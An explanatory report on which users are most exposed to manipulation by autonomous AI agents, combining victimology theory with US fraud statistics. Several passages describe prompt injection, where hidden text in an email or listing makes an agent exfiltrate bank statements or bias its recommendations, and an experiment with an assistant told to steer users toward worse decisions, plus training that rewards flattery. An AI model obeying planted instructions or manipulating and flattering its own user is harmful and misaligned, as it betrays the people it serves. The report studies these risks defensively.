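# Which users are most exposed to manipulation by autonomous AI agents

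## How could an AI agent manipulate someone, and what does being exposed mean?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools, messages or accounts with little supervision. Manipulation is influence that works by bypassing or impairing a person's reasoning rather than by giving reasons and evidence. An agent can be involved in manipulation in several ways. A scammer can use an agent to target strangers, an attacker can compromise an agent that already works for the victim, or an assistant can manipulate its own user. Criminologists have studied the victims of human fraudsters for decades, but research on who would suffer most from manipulation by agents is much newer and borrows heavily from that work.

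### What counts as an agent

The field has no agreed definition of the word. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, compare the wordings of two leading companies. OpenAI calls agents "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic's definition turns on whether a language model directs its own process and its own use of tools. (A language model is the kind of AI, trained on very large amounts of text, that runs chatbots such as ChatGPT.)

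Developers make an agent by building software around a language model. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how this software connects the model to a memory, a web browser and a computer interface, so that it can plan, act and plan again. If someone asks for a cheap flight, a plain chatbot writes advice, whereas an agent can search the airlines' sites, compare fares and, if the user has given it a card number, buy the ticket.

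Agents are increasingly used to take actions as well as to read information. Stein (2026) examined about 177,000 public tools that developers had made for agents in *How are AI agents used?*. Tools that change something outside the agent, such as by sending an email or editing a file, rose from 27% to 65% of all use in the 16 months to February 2026. Two thirds of the tools are for software development and most of the actions are medium-stakes, but some tools carry out financial transactions. Agents that can make payments or send messages can cause harm directly, whereas a system that only talks has to work through a person's decisions.

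Many assistants and companion apps still do little besides talk, so they are borderline cases of AI agents. But much of the evidence on how AI steers its own users comes from them.

### What counts as manipulation

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) defines persuasion broadly as any influence that aims to change what a person believes or does. In rational persuasion, the benign form, the persuader is open about the goal and offers facts and reasons that the other person can weigh and reject. Manipulation bypasses or impairs that weighing by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information. Deception, which deliberately causes a false belief, is a type of manipulation. Coercion is separate because it forcibly narrows the person's options.

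Suppose a salesman wants a customer to move her savings to another fund. If he shows her the fees on both funds, he persuades her rationally. If he flatters her into signing without reading, he manipulates her, perhaps without saying anything false. If he invents a deadline, he deceives her, and if he threatens to publish her private photographs, he coerces her.

Real scams can blur the line between deception and coercion. *Exposed to Scams* (DeLiema, Fletcher and colleagues, 2019) surveyed 1,408 Americans and Canadians who had reported a scam, one of whom described a caller who sounded like a sheriff's deputy and threatened immediate arrest. The threat felt like coercion, but if the caller had no power to arrest anyone, it was a false belief that he had planted, which the DeepMind scheme counts as deception. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), which concerns agents that influence other agents,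 uses a different scheme. It treats persuasion, deception and coercion as separate processes and notes that deception and coercion together can create the illusion that the target has no way out.

The line between legitimate influence and manipulation is also disputed. Bengio and colleagues report that researchers disagree about how to identify harmful manipulation. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) describes manipulation as often covert and gives emotional framing as an example of influence that bypasses the merits of an argument, but many honest appeals are also emotional. This dispute probably matters less than it seems for identifying who gets hurt. Investment scams, romance scams and impersonations are clearly manipulative, and according to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), they are often the source of older Americans' reported losses of more than $100,000.

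Akbulut and colleagues also distinguish two kinds of harm from manipulation. "Process harm" occurs even when manipulation fails, because the attempt disrespects the person's ability to decide. "Outcome harm" occurs only when manipulation changes what the person believes or does in a way that goes against their interests. A ranking of users by the harm they face is mainly about outcome harm.

### Three routes to the user

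**An outside agent** works for someone else and approaches the person, as a scammer would. For example, a man gets a friendly text that seems meant for another number. He replies to say so, the sender apologises, and they get talking. Some weeks later the new friend mentions how well her cryptocurrency is doing. This is romance-baiting, a scam in which the offender, usually an organised criminal group, builds affection or friendship over weeks and then steers the victim into a fake investment. The man did not invite the contact, and although he can see every message, he cannot see that software is writing them or what they are for.

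The scam already runs partly on AI. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 scam insiders, most of them trafficking survivors whom gangs had forced to work in guarded compounds in Southeast Asia. They found that language models were widely used there. In one operation of about 300 people that they mapped, 87% of the staff did the messaging that comes before any request for money, the part an agent could most easily take over.

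**A compromised agent** is the user's own agent after a third party has corrupted what it reads, remembers or does. The most common method is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides an instruction in a web page or email. The agent reads this text together with the user's request, so it can follow the attacker's instruction as though the user had given it. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to answer the emails that came in overnight. One email contains text that an attacker wrote for the agent, and this text causes the agent to find the user's bank statements and send them to the attacker.

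The attacker here is whoever planted the text, and the user invited only the agent. Unless the agent asks for confirmation before a sensitive step, the user sees very little, perhaps just an inbox full of answered mail. The attacker manipulates only the agent, and robs the user. In another of OpenAI's examples, the attack can also affect the user's judgement. Hidden text in an apartment listing leads the agent to recommend that apartment regardless of what the user wanted, and the user then considers a recommendation that seems to come from their own agent.

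**A manipulative assistant** steers its own user because of its training or its operator's aims. In *Detecting Malicious AI Agents Through Simulated Interactions*, Pi, Becker and Bettison (2025) instructed an assistant to lead users towards worse decisions, then staged a conversation in which the user wonders whether to report unethical behaviour at work. The assistant praised the integrity of the user's father, described a ruined career, and then proposed a quieter course that would protect the user's job and let them keep feeding their dog.

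In this case the user starts the conversation and can read all of it, and only the aim is hidden. The offender is the hardest to identify. It may be a company that wants sales or longer sessions. Bengio and colleagues report that many companies have begun to place sponsored content in AI chats. It is also possible that no one intends the manipulation. Developers commonly have people rate a model's answers, then adjust the model towards the answers that score well. If flattery or false comfort scores well, this training can make the model do it more.

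These differences determine how much a user's own caution protects them. A wary person can delete a stranger's text message, but caution does little against an instruction that only their agent reads.

### Four things that "exposed" can mean

A person may be exposed in the sense that would-be manipulators often make contact. They may be exposed because an offender, having made contact with many people, picks them out as worth pursuing. They may be likely to give in once an attempt is under way. Or they may be likely to suffer badly if it succeeds. Researchers have separate words for these: exposure in the narrow sense, target suitability, susceptibility and severity. The users who are "most exposed" overall are those who face the greatest expected harm, and that depends on all four:

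*expected harm = number of contacts × share that the offender pursues × chance of giving in × average damage*

Someone who is contacted more and gives in more often than another person can still have a smaller expected loss, as an invented example shows. One person receives 200 approaches in a year. Scammers pursue 10 of them, the person gives in to one pursuit in 20, and each success costs $500, for an expected loss of $250. Another person receives 20 approaches, scammers pursue 5, and the person gives in to one pursuit in 50. But each success costs $50,000, so the expected loss is $5,000. A guardian is any person, institution or device that could notice an attempt and stop it. Guardians can reduce the expected loss at several of these steps, and in routine activity theory the absence of a guardian is a condition for crime.

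Data on fraud by humans show the same pattern. In the survey by DeLiema and colleagues, 47% of respondents never engaged with the scammer, 30% engaged but lost nothing, and 23% lost money. The telephone was the most common channel, with 553 reports, but only 11% of those respondents lost money. Half of the 123 who met the scam on a website lost money. That is about 61 victims for each channel, although the telephone had more than four times as many reports. The respondents had all chosen to report a scam, so these rates do not apply to the general public.

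Different people are also most exposed at different steps. Older adults report more scam attempts in which they lost nothing, as DeLiema and colleagues note, so they rank high on contact, or at least on reporting it. To select targets, the romance-baiting operators whom Gressel and colleagues interviewed asked early on about age, job and investment experience, and dropped people who seemed unpromising. They looked for money and for signs of susceptibility such as loneliness.

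The figures conflict on whether younger or older people are more likely to give in. The law firm Orrick (2026) summarises a US consumer bureau's report in which people in their twenties lose money to fraud more often than people in their seventies. BBB Institute for Marketplace Trust's *2025 BBB Scam Tracker Risk Report Findings Older Adults* (2026) finds that people aged 65 and over are the most likely of any age group to lose money once a scammer has targeted them. These findings can both be true, because how often an age group loses money depends on how many scams reach it as well as on how its members respond. The BBB figure also covers only people who filed a report.

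Measured by dollars lost, older people clearly seem to be the most severely harmed. Among victims aged 60 and over, the 6% who lost at least $100,000 account for 70% of the age group's losses, according to Inland News Today's *Reported fraud losses among older Americans hit $3 billion in 2025* (2026). Novak (2026) notes in *New Data Show How Much Worse Scams Are Getting* that older people lose more partly because they have more to lose, since baby boomers hold about 51% of American wealth.

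Dollar losses are a poor measure of harm, though. In a survey by DeLiema and colleagues, 38% of respondents who lost money said they probably or certainly could not find $2,000 in an emergency, compared with 20% of those who did not lose money. The scam itself may have left some of them short. Still, the median loss was $600, which can hurt a household without savings more than a much larger loss hurts a wealthy one. DeLiema and colleagues also cite earlier research in which 65% of fraud victims reported at least one serious non-financial harm, such as stress or ill health.

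The four parts differ on the other routes. With a compromised agent, contact means whatever the agent reads, text on a public page need not single out anyone, and the agent gives in rather than the user. With a manipulative assistant, contact means hours of use, and nobody has to single out the user, because the user chose to come to the assistant.

### What kinds of evidence exist

Government agencies collect fraud complaints every year, and researchers survey victims and interview offenders, but total losses are still uncertain. Americans aged 60 and over reported losing about $3 billion in 2025, but most fraud goes unreported. The FTC's estimates of the true figure range from $13.3 billion to $119.5 billion, according to Inland News Today.

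Evidence about agents comes mostly from experiments. In the largest of those mentioned so far, by Akbulut and colleagues, 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India discussed public policy, finance or health with a model that had a hidden goal. Ethics rules keep such studies away from serious harm, so they measure changes of belief and small commitments of money. Gressel and colleagues ran a study closer to a real scam, in which 22 people exchanged messages for a week with two partners they believed were human, though one was a language model. Participants complied with the model's requests 46% of the time, compared with 18% for the human operator. The effect is large, but 22 people are too few to show which kinds of people are more at risk.

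Other studies use no human participants. In a study by Pi and colleagues, the users were language models playing characters. They accepted a malicious assistant's advice in 15% of scenarios without a further exchange and in 36% with one. This is a reason to test longer conversations on real people, but it doesn't yet show how real people would respond.

In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues found little systematic evidence that AI manipulation was widespread in the real world or more effective than manipulation by humans, though they noted that embarrassment keeps people from reporting AI-driven fraud. Google searched an archive of the public web for hidden instructions to AI systems and found mostly pranks and attempts at self-promotion, with a few crude attempts to steal data. Malicious examples rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. The archive excludes most social media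 and the instructions attackers send by email. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* described the most effective real-world attacks as increasingly like social engineering, which means tricking people instead of breaking into machines.

Evidence from human fraud therefore applies better to some of the three routes than to others. It is a fair guide to outside agents, which do a human scammer's job, although lower labour costs may change which targets are profitable. It is a much weaker guide to compromised agents, because the attack may not involve the victim's own judgement at all.

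## How does victimology explain who becomes a victim?

Victimology is the study of crime victims, including why some people become victims. It began in the 1940s with Hans von Hentig and Benjamin Mendelsohn, who studied what victims contributed to the crimes against them. Its best-known theories date from the late 1970s, when large surveys let criminologists compare victims with everyone else. Those theories were about burglary, robbery and assault, so they need some adapting before they apply to AI agents.

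### Lifestyle and contact with offenders

*Toward a Theory of Personal Criminal Victimization* (Hindelang, Gottfredson and Garofalo, 1980) sets out the lifestyle-exposure theory, first published in 1978. Lifestyle here means a person's daily routine of work and leisure. Society expects different things of people depending on their age, sex and other characteristics, and their income and housing limit what they can do. People adapt by settling into routines, some of which bring them into contact with offenders more often than others.

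The National Institute of Justice's *Victims of Crime* (1981) gives marriage as an example. Single people would be more likely than married people to become victims because their lifestyle more often puts them in risky places, at risky times, among risky people. Hindelang and colleagues also link higher risk to being alone on the street at night and to spending time with people outside the family, whether or not they are strangers. Contact leads to victimization only if the offender also sees the person as convenient, desirable and vulnerable.

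Answering unknown numbers or chatting to strangers on a dating site might be the online equivalent of a night on the street. With a compromised agent, exposure depends on the agent's routine. An agent that only reads its owner's calendar will rarely encounter an attacker's text, but one that browses the open web and opens email from strangers may encounter it often.

Garofalo (1987), in *Reassessing the Lifestyle Model of Criminal Victimization*, reviewed the criticism that the lifestyle model is true by definition. If a robbery is enough to prove that the victim had a risky lifestyle, no robbery could count against the model. A fair test has to measure people's routines separately from whether they became victims. Garofalo also revised the model so that a target's attractiveness and differences between individuals affect risk directly, regardless of lifestyle.

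### Three conditions for a crime

Lawrence Cohen and Marcus Felson proposed routine activity theory in 1979 to explain why crime in the United States had risen after the Second World War even though people were getting richer. They argued that prosperity had created more opportunities for crime. More women went out to work or to college, which left more homes empty during the day, and those homes held more goods that a thief could carry away. Crime could therefore rise even if no more people were inclined to commit it.

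According to routine activity theory, a crime needs a motivated offender, a suitable target and no capable guardian in the same place at the same time. A guardian is someone whose presence makes the crime harder, usually someone like a neighbour or co-worker rather than a police officer. The offender must be able as well as willing to commit the crime, which makes the theory well suited to AI agents. Language models may not make anyone more dishonest, but they let a willing scammer who writes poor English send fluent messages to thousands of people.

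Cohen, Kluegel and Land (1981), in *Social Inequality and Predatory Criminal Victimization*, turned the theory into formal propositions with five risk factors:

- **Exposure** is how visible and accessible the target is to potential offenders.
- **Proximity** is how close the target is to the places where potential offenders live.
- **Attractiveness** is how much an offender would want the target.
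- **Guardianship** is how well people or devices protect it.
- **The definition of the crime** matters because each crime restricts who can be a victim. Burglary, for instance, requires a building to enter.

Exposure and proximity both affect how often offenders can reach someone. Cohen and colleagues tested their propositions for assault, burglary and personal larceny on a representative sample of Americans. They found that, other things being equal, the poor, the nonwhite and the old were not the most likely victims, although people usually consider them the most vulnerable. Older people had a lower risk of all three crimes.

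The result about age can't be applied directly to fraud, because staying at home in the evening protects people from muggers but not from fraudulent telephone calls.

### What makes a target suitable

In a 1998 paper for the British Home Office, Felson and Ronald Clarke described a suitable target by its value, inertia, visibility and access. Value is what the target is worth to the offender. Inertia is whatever makes it hard to move, such as the weight of a washing machine. Visibility is whether the offender knows about it, and access is how easily the offender can get to it and away again. A phone on a café table is valuable, light, in plain view, and easy to reach and leave with.

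Inertia applies to money as well as to physical goods. Savings in a pension that takes weeks to pay out are hard to steal quickly, whereas the owner can send cryptocurrency in minutes and usually can't get it back. A public post about an inheritance makes money visible, and an inbox open to strangers gives attackers access to its owner. For an attacker who wants to corrupt someone's agent, the value lies in the accounts that the agent can use. Spending limits and requests for confirmation add inertia, and every page or email that the agent reads gives access to it.

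David Finkelhor and Nancy Asdigian argued in 1996 that lifestyle theories explain too little about crimes against children. The theories help explain why a stranger robs a teenager outdoors, but a child whose father beats him at home is not at risk because of his routine. Finkelhor and Asdigian proposed instead that offenders choose people whose characteristics match what the offender wants, which they called target congruence. The match can take three forms: vulnerability, where the person is less able to resist; gratifiability, where the person has something the offender wants; and antagonism, where something about the person provokes the offender's anger or jealousy.

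If this is right, no one is an ideal target for every offender. A lonely man with no savings is worth little to an investment scammer. But he could be worth a lot to a company that earns more the longer people talk to its companion app, because he has many free evenings and few people to spend them with. Who is most gratifiable therefore depends on the route. Antagonism probably matters least, since the offenders here mostly want money or attention, though it would matter if someone used an agent to torment a former partner.

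### Guardians, handlers and place managers

John Eck extended routine activity theory in the 1990s by pairing each of its parts with someone who could prevent the crime. A guardian protects the target. A handler, an idea Eck took from Felson, is someone with influence over the offender, such as a parent or probation officer. A place manager, such as a landlord or bartender, runs the place where the crime would happen.

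A parent can restrain a teenager partly because the teenager cares what the parent thinks. This doesn't work on software, so the nearest equivalent to a handler is whoever can change it or switch it off. If a scammer rents a language model through an online account, the company behind the model can train it to refuse or close the account. The company no longer has that power if the scammer has downloaded an open-weight model, which anyone can run on their own computer, so the only handlers left are people with influence over the scammer.

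Automation may also remove an informal check. The forced workers in the compounds Gressel and colleagues studied might warn a victim or do the job badly on purpose, but a language model that replaces them is unlikely to do either.

Place managers are easier to find, because online places have owners. The table shows who might fill each role on the three routes.

| Role | Outside agent | Compromised agent | Manipulative assistant |
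|---|---|---|---|
| Offender | The scammer who runs the agent | Whoever planted the hidden text | The operator, or no one if training caused the behaviour by accident |
| Target | The person's money | The accounts and files that the agent can reach | The user's time, money or beliefs |
| Guardian | A relative, a friend or the bank | A confirmation step, or the bank | A friend who notices a change in the user |
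| Handler | The company that supplies the model, if it can still cut the scammer off | Police, if they can find the attacker | Regulators, courts and the operator's own staff |
| Place manager | The phone company, dating site or messaging app | The website or email service that carries the text, and the agent's developer | The operator, and perhaps an app store |

Manipulative assistants are an awkward case because the operator, who is best placed to change the software and supervise the conversations, may also profit from the manipulation. Someone outside the company therefore has to prevent it, but outsiders may not be able to see the conversations.

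When planted text compromises an agent, the developer has no influence over whoever planted it. The developer can make the agent harder to fool and limit what it may do without asking, which is a place manager's job.

### From the theories to an expected loss

These theories explain who becomes a victim better than they explain how much the victim suffers. The formula for expected harm covers both, and guardians can have a term of their own in it:

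*expected yearly loss = contacts × chance of giving in × chance that nobody stops it × loss*

Here, contacts include only the attempts that an offender pursues. The terms are multiplied because a crime needs all of its conditions at once. If a person has no contacts, or if someone always steps in, the expected loss is zero.

In a hypothetical example, person A has 50 contacts a year and person B has 300. Each gives in to one contact in 500 (0.002), and for both there is an 80% chance that nobody steps in. A successful scam costs A $40,000 and B $500.

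- A: 50 × 0.002 × 0.8 × $40,000 = $3,200
- B: 300 × 0.002 × 0.8 × $500 = $240

B becomes a victim about once every two years and A about once every twelve or thirteen years, so B is a victim six times as often. But A's expected loss is more than thirteen times as large. A survey that recorded only whether people had lost money to a scam in the past year would make B look in greater danger.

Under this formula, protection also saves more money for A than for B. If a bank's checks cut the chance that nobody steps in from 0.8 to 0.4, A saves $1,600 a year and B saves $120. If AI agents made contact cheaper and everyone received ten times as many contacts, both losses would grow tenfold and A would still lose more. B would need 4,000 contacts a year to match A's present loss.

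In practice, the formula's terms affect one another. A person who has paid once may attract more scammers, which raises the number of contacts. A very large transfer may be more likely to alarm a bank than a small one. The formula also ranks only financial losses and does not account for suffering.

Victimology applies best to outside agents. Two people who use the same software with the same settings may face the same chance of their agent being compromised, however careful each of them is. The harm from a manipulative assistant may build up over months, and much of it may not be financial, so a dollar figure measures it poorly.

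### How well do the theories work online?

Routine activity theory requires the offender and the target to meet in the same place at the same time. Yar (2005) asked whether this requirement makes sense on the internet, where a scammer can send a message that someone on another continent reads hours later. Proximity is also a problem, because every inbox is about equally near to offenders, unlike streets. Yar concluded that the theory's main concepts can largely be adapted, but that the differences are too great to apply the whole theory unchanged.

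Eck and Clarke offered a partial answer in 2003 when they suggested that a network such as the post or the telephone can take the place of a physical location. The sender and receiver meet through the network, even if the receiver reads the message hours later. *Bridging Information Security and Environmental Criminology Research to Better Mitigate Cybercrime* (2019) similarly describes the internet as rooted in the real world without being bound by its space and time. Agents make timing matter even less, since they can answer whenever the target is awake.

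Tests of routine activity theory on real victims have had mixed results. *Applying routine activity theory to cybercrime* (Leukfeldt and Yar, 2016) examined six kinds of cybercrime in a sample of 9,161 people. Visibility clearly played a part in who became a victim. Accessibility and personal guardianship, meaning the person's own knowledge and awareness, mattered for only some of the crimes. The target's value and technical guardianship, such as antivirus software, had almost no effect.

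The small effect of value can still fit the theory if many online offenders send the same message to everybody, because they then don't need to know who is rich. This also matches the example of A and B, where A's wealth raises the loss from each successful attempt but not the number of attempts. Value might matter more to an offender who puts weeks of work into each target.

*A Systematic Literature Review of Routine Activity Theory's Applicability in Cybercrimes* (Ahmad and Thurasamy, 2022) compared 24 papers. Online shopping and online banking raised the risk of fraud and of attacks such as hacking. In most of the large studies, time on social networks did not predict fraud or phishing, the use of fake messages or websites to collect passwords and bank details. *Routine citizen Internet practices and cyber victimization*, which surveyed 1,206 people in Virginia in 2022, supports routine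 activity theory overall but finds time online to be a poor measure of contact with offenders. The risk seems to depend more on what people do online than on how long they spend there.

Posting personal information did not raise the risk in most of the studies that Ahmad and Thurasamy reviewed. Ahmad and Thurasamy suggest that phishers may prefer long lists of email addresses to searching for individuals. But Reyns (2015), in *A routine activity perspective*, found in Canadian survey data from 2009 that people with information about themselves online were more often victims of phishing, hacking and malware. An agent that reads thousands of profiles cheaply could make such information more useful to offenders than it was at the time of these surveys.

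Reyns found, surprisingly, that people with more online guardianship, or protection, were more likely to be victims, and several of the studies in Ahmad and Thurasamy's review found the same for antivirus software. The software probably didn't cause the attacks. Some victims may have installed it after being attacked, but most of these studies questioned people only once, so they could not tell which came first. One study in the review followed people over time and found that victims did protect themselves more after an attack, but that this did not lower their later risk.

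Another team recorded how 1,886 people behaved online, including how strong their passwords were and how they handled phishing emails, and asked them a year later whether they had become victims. Few of the behaviours, routines or personal characteristics affected the odds. Because the team measured behaviour first and did not rely on people's own accounts of how careful they are, these weak results deserve more weight than the stronger correlations in one-off surveys.

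The evidence on other kinds of guardian is no clearer. In the Virginia survey, *Routine citizen Internet practices and cyber victimization*, protective measures accounted for part of the link between contact with offenders and victimisation. But in a survey of 905 mail-fraud victims, living with other people made no difference to how often they were defrauded, and a housemate can protect a victim only if the victim mentions the letter.

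Pooling the studies helps only a little. *Cyber-Routine Activities Theory and Cybercrime Victimization*, a 2017 meta-analysis that began with 88 studies, reports significant effects for both online lifestyle and digital guardianship. But a significant effect can be small, and most of the disagreement is about which measures work for which crimes. *Self-Control and Victimization* (2014) pooled 66 studies of a rival explanation, that people with low self-control end up in risky situations, and found self-control to be a "modest yet consistent" predictor. Personal traits therefore probably explain some of what opportunity theories leave out.

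Many surveys ask only whether someone became a victim, so they don't separate being contacted by a fraudster from being susceptible to the fraud. *Risk factors for fraud victimization*, which used a representative Dutch sample, measures the two separately. Ahmad and Thurasamy left romance scams out of their review, which is an important gap because those crimes most resemble what an outside AI agent would do if it manipulated someone over a long period.

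On this evidence, the theories are useful for identifying what researchers should ask about, namely contacts, targets and guardians, but they are poor at predicting which individual will be the next victim. They don't yet provide reliable numbers for the formula.

### Do these theories blame the victim?

Explaining risk by what people do can easily lead to blaming victims for not acting differently, and victimology has some history of this. Mendelsohn classified victims by how much guilt they shared with the offender, and later researchers looked for ways victims had "precipitated" crimes, including rape. Even Hindelang and colleagues list victim precipitation among the factors that determine personal crime.

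In 1986, the Norwegian criminologist Nils Christie used the term "ideal victim" for the kind of person who most easily gets sympathy as a victim. His example was an old woman on her way home in the middle of the day after caring for her sick sister. A big man hits her on the head and takes her bag to buy drugs. She is weak, she was doing something respectable in a place where she had every right to be, and her attacker was a stranger and plainly bad. Christie contrasted her with a young man in a bar who is hit and robbed by an acquaintance. The young man gets less sympathy, even if his injuries are worse.

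Fraud victims rarely fit Christie's description. They usually sent the money themselves, sometimes in the hope of a profit, and many believed the offender was a friend. Cassandra Cross, an Australian criminologist, interviewed older people in Queensland about online fraud for a 2015 article. She found that people commonly saw victims as greedy and gullible and joked about them, and that even people who had been defrauded could share this view.

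Victims of AI agents may fit it even less well. A user whose agent emptied their account may be told they should not have given it access. Someone manipulated by a companion app chose the app, enjoyed it and may have paid for it, and there may be no villain.

Blaming victims does practical damage as well as hurting them. The National Institute of Justice's review describes a "secondary victimization", in which the public and the justice system respond to victims with indifference or even hostility. Victims who expect that response have a reason to keep quiet, and if they do, they can't get help from a relative or a bank. If some groups are more ashamed than others, the statistics will also understate how much fraud they suffer.

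Defenders reply that the theories describe opportunity, not fault. Someone who leaves a window open makes a burglary more likely, but the burglar is still to blame. People also do not choose their routines freely, so a high-risk lifestyle can reflect constraint rather than moral failing. Hindelang and colleagues pointed out that Black Americans had less choice about where to live than white Americans with the same income, and so were less able to keep away from offenders.

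This reply works for the theories themselves, since none of them implies that a likely victim is to blame, but it works less well for how people use them. Routine activity theory takes the offender's motivation for granted, which leaves the victim's behaviour as an obvious thing to change, and telling people to be careful is easy for a company or a government. But the same theory also includes handlers and place managers. For a compromised agent in particular, the people with the most power to prevent the crime are those who build the agent and run the services it reads.

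## Are older people the most frequent victims of fraud?

Older people are probably not the most frequent victims of fraud. American data suggest that younger adults lose money to fraud more often, but that older people lose much more when they are defrauded and are somewhat more likely to pay again. Most of this evidence comes from complaints, which most victims never file.

### Complaints to the FBI

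The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* covers complaints of scams, hacking, extortion and other online crime made to its Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3). People aged 60 and over filed 201,266 of the 1,008,597 complaints in 2025, or 20%. They reported $7.748 billion of the $20.877 billion in losses, or 37%.

| Age | Complaints | Reported losses | Average per complaint | Average per investment fraud complaint |
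|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 20 | 31,254 | $67 million | $2,100 | $18,900 |
| 20–29 | 112,069 | $563 million | $5,000 | $26,700 |
| 30–39 | 153,293 | $1.7 billion | $11,100 | $51,400 |
| 40–49 | 167,066 | $3.0 billion | $17,700 | $83,900 |
| 50–59 | 124,820 | $3.7 billion | $29,600 | $136,900 |
| 60 and over | 201,266 | $7.7 billion | $38,500 | $207,900 |

The oldest group has the most complaints partly because it includes everyone aged 60 and over, while the other adult groups cover ten years each. People in this group filed about 29% of the online fraud complaints that gave an age, which is close to their share of the American adult population, about three in ten.

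The average loss, however, rises with every age group, and for people aged 60 and over it is nearly eight times that of people in their twenties. Some of this gap exists because younger people report different crimes. People in their twenties filed 22,061 complaints about sextortion, in which someone threatens to publish sexual images of the victim, with an average loss of about $330. But the gap is just as wide within investment fraud, so wealth probably matters more than the type of crime.

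Complaints from people aged 60 and over rose by 37% from 2024, and their losses rose by 59%. Some news reports, including HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*, mistakenly give 37% as the increase in losses. Different crimes drove the two increases. Complaints about phishing and similar messages more than doubled, from 23,252 to 48,064. This increase accounts for nearly half of the extra complaints, but the average loss per phishing complaint was only about $1,600. Investment fraud accounts for more than half of the extra losses.

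### Complaints that mention AI

In 2025 the FBI also counted, for the first time, complaints that mention AI. There were 22,364, with losses of $893 million. People aged 60 and over filed 3,143 of these complaints (14%) and reported $352 million of the losses (39%).

These figures can't show how much fraud AI causes. A complaint counts as AI-related if it "contains a reference to artificial intelligence", and what victims write depends on what they know or suspect. Someone who exchanged messages with a language model for a month may not realize it and so won't mention it. An investor in a fake fund that promised AI-powered trading may well mention AI, even if a human scammer wrote every word. And when a scammer did use AI, the scam might have worked without it.

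The FBI reports losses of $632 million in investment complaints that mention AI, out of more than $8 billion in all investment complaints. It concludes that many victims don't realise how far AI may be involved. That may be true, but the gap would look the same if most of these scammers had not used AI.

The averages also don't show whether AI makes scams more costly. Investment complaints that mention AI had an average loss of about $145,000, compared with $118,500 for all investment complaints. For romance and similar scams, the average was lower when the complaint mentioned AI, about $30,000 compared with $40,000 overall. The low share of older people among AI-related complaints doesn't show that scammers use AI on them less, because older victims may be less likely to suspect it. Novak notes that the FTC's latest report on older consumers has no data on AI scams.

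### Do younger adults lose money more often?

The FTC runs a separate complaint database, Consumer Sentinel, and excludes the FBI's complaints when it analyzes the data by age. The FTC's *Protecting Older Consumers 2024–2025* (2025) adjusts for the size of each age group. In 2024, people aged 60 and over were less likely than people aged 18 to 59 to report losing money, and much more likely to report a scam in which they lost none. They were also less likely to report losing money in 2023.

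The newest figures are similar. Rijo (2026) reports in *Older Americans lost $3 billion to fraud in 2025, FTC tells Congress* that people aged 60 and over filed 469,597 fraud reports in 2025, but only about 123,000 (26%) mentioned a loss.

The share of fraud reports that involve a loss falls with age, from 51% for people aged 19 and under to 21% for people aged 80 and over, according to *Five Fraud Stats From 2025*. That share depends partly on how often people report failed attempts, so the figures don't show that teenagers are more than twice as likely to fall for a scam. An 82-year-old who hangs up on a fake Medicare caller and reports the call lowers the percentage for her age group, while a student who deletes a fake job offer probably doesn't report it.

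In the Better Business Bureau complaints cited earlier (BBB Institute for Marketplace Trust), the share is instead highest among people aged 65 and over. But both figures are shares of voluntary reports, so neither measures susceptibility well. The FTC's per-capita comparison is better, although it still depends on victims reporting the fraud.

Which age group loses money more often also depends on the scam. Fletcher (2025), in *FTC Data Insights*, writes that younger adults were much more likely to report losing money to online shopping, investment and job scams. In the 2025 data that Novak describes, older adults were more than four times as likely as younger people to report losing money to a tech support scam, and 48% more likely to report losing money to a romance scam. Romance scams are an important exception here because AI agents are well suited to running them.

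Surveys avoid some of the problems with complaints, because researchers approach people instead of waiting for them to come forward. DeLiema, Deevy and colleagues (2018) analysed three rounds of a survey of older Americans, from 2008, 2010 and 2012. The younger respondents in this group reported fraud significantly more often, as did men, better-educated people and people with depression. No single characteristic predicted fraud reliably in all three rounds. The survey can't compare people in their seventies with people in their twenties, but it doesn't support the idea that the risk rises steadily through old age. It also misses any fraud that respondents didn't recognise or weren't willing to admit.

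The median reported loss does rise with age. According to AARP, an American organisation for older people, it was about $417 for people in their twenties and $1,000 for people in their seventies in the FTC's 2024 data. For people aged 80 and over, the median in the FTC's data was $1,650, and it rose to $2,000 in 2025.

Even these medians are modest, and they don't reflect most of the money lost. Half of the people aged 60 and over who reported a loss in 2024 had lost $900 or less, but a few very large losses raised the average to about $22,000. After adjusting for population, the FTC found older adults nearly twice as likely as younger adults to report losing more than $100,000.

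Such losses also explain most of the recent growth. Between 2020 and 2024, the number of older adults who reported losing less than $10,000 rose by 39%, while the number who reported losing more than $100,000 rose by 351%, from 1,136 to 5,125. In 2025, 6,769 older adults reported losses that large, according to Inland News Today. Older people therefore seem to have a higher expected loss than younger people, even if they are less likely to lose anything.

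### Victims who never report

All of these comparisons could be wrong if some age groups report fraud less than others. The FTC cites surveys in which only 4.8% of fraud victims had complained to a Better Business Bureau or a government body. Most of those victims had lost small sums, with a median loss of $100 in the 2017 round.

Devesh Raval, an economist at the FTC, tried a more direct method. He took the customer records of companies in nine FTC fraud cases and checked which customers had complained. On average, 2.0% had done so in cases where the average loss was under $1,000, and 6.7% in cases where it was higher. The FTC uses these rates to estimate the true total. In 2024, people of all ages reported $154 million in losses below $1,000 and $12.6 billion in larger ones:

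*$154 million ÷ 0.02 + $12.6 billion ÷ 0.067 ≈ $196 billion*

The FTC estimates that people aged 60 and over lost between $10.1 billion and $81.5 billion to fraud in 2024.

The range is so wide because large losses make up nearly all the money, and their reporting rate is the least certain. None of the nine cases had an average loss of $10,000 or more, so the calculation assumes that someone who loses $300,000 is no more likely to complain than someone who loses $3,000. If half of the people with losses above $1,000 complained, the total for all ages would be about $33 billion instead of $196 billion.

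Comparing age groups by their complaints can mislead if older and younger victims report fraud at different rates. If one in 20 young victims complained but only one in 40 older victims did, equal numbers of complaints per head would mean that older people were victims twice as often. The FTC says its own results could mean that older adults are better at avoiding losses, more inclined to report scams that cost them nothing, or both.

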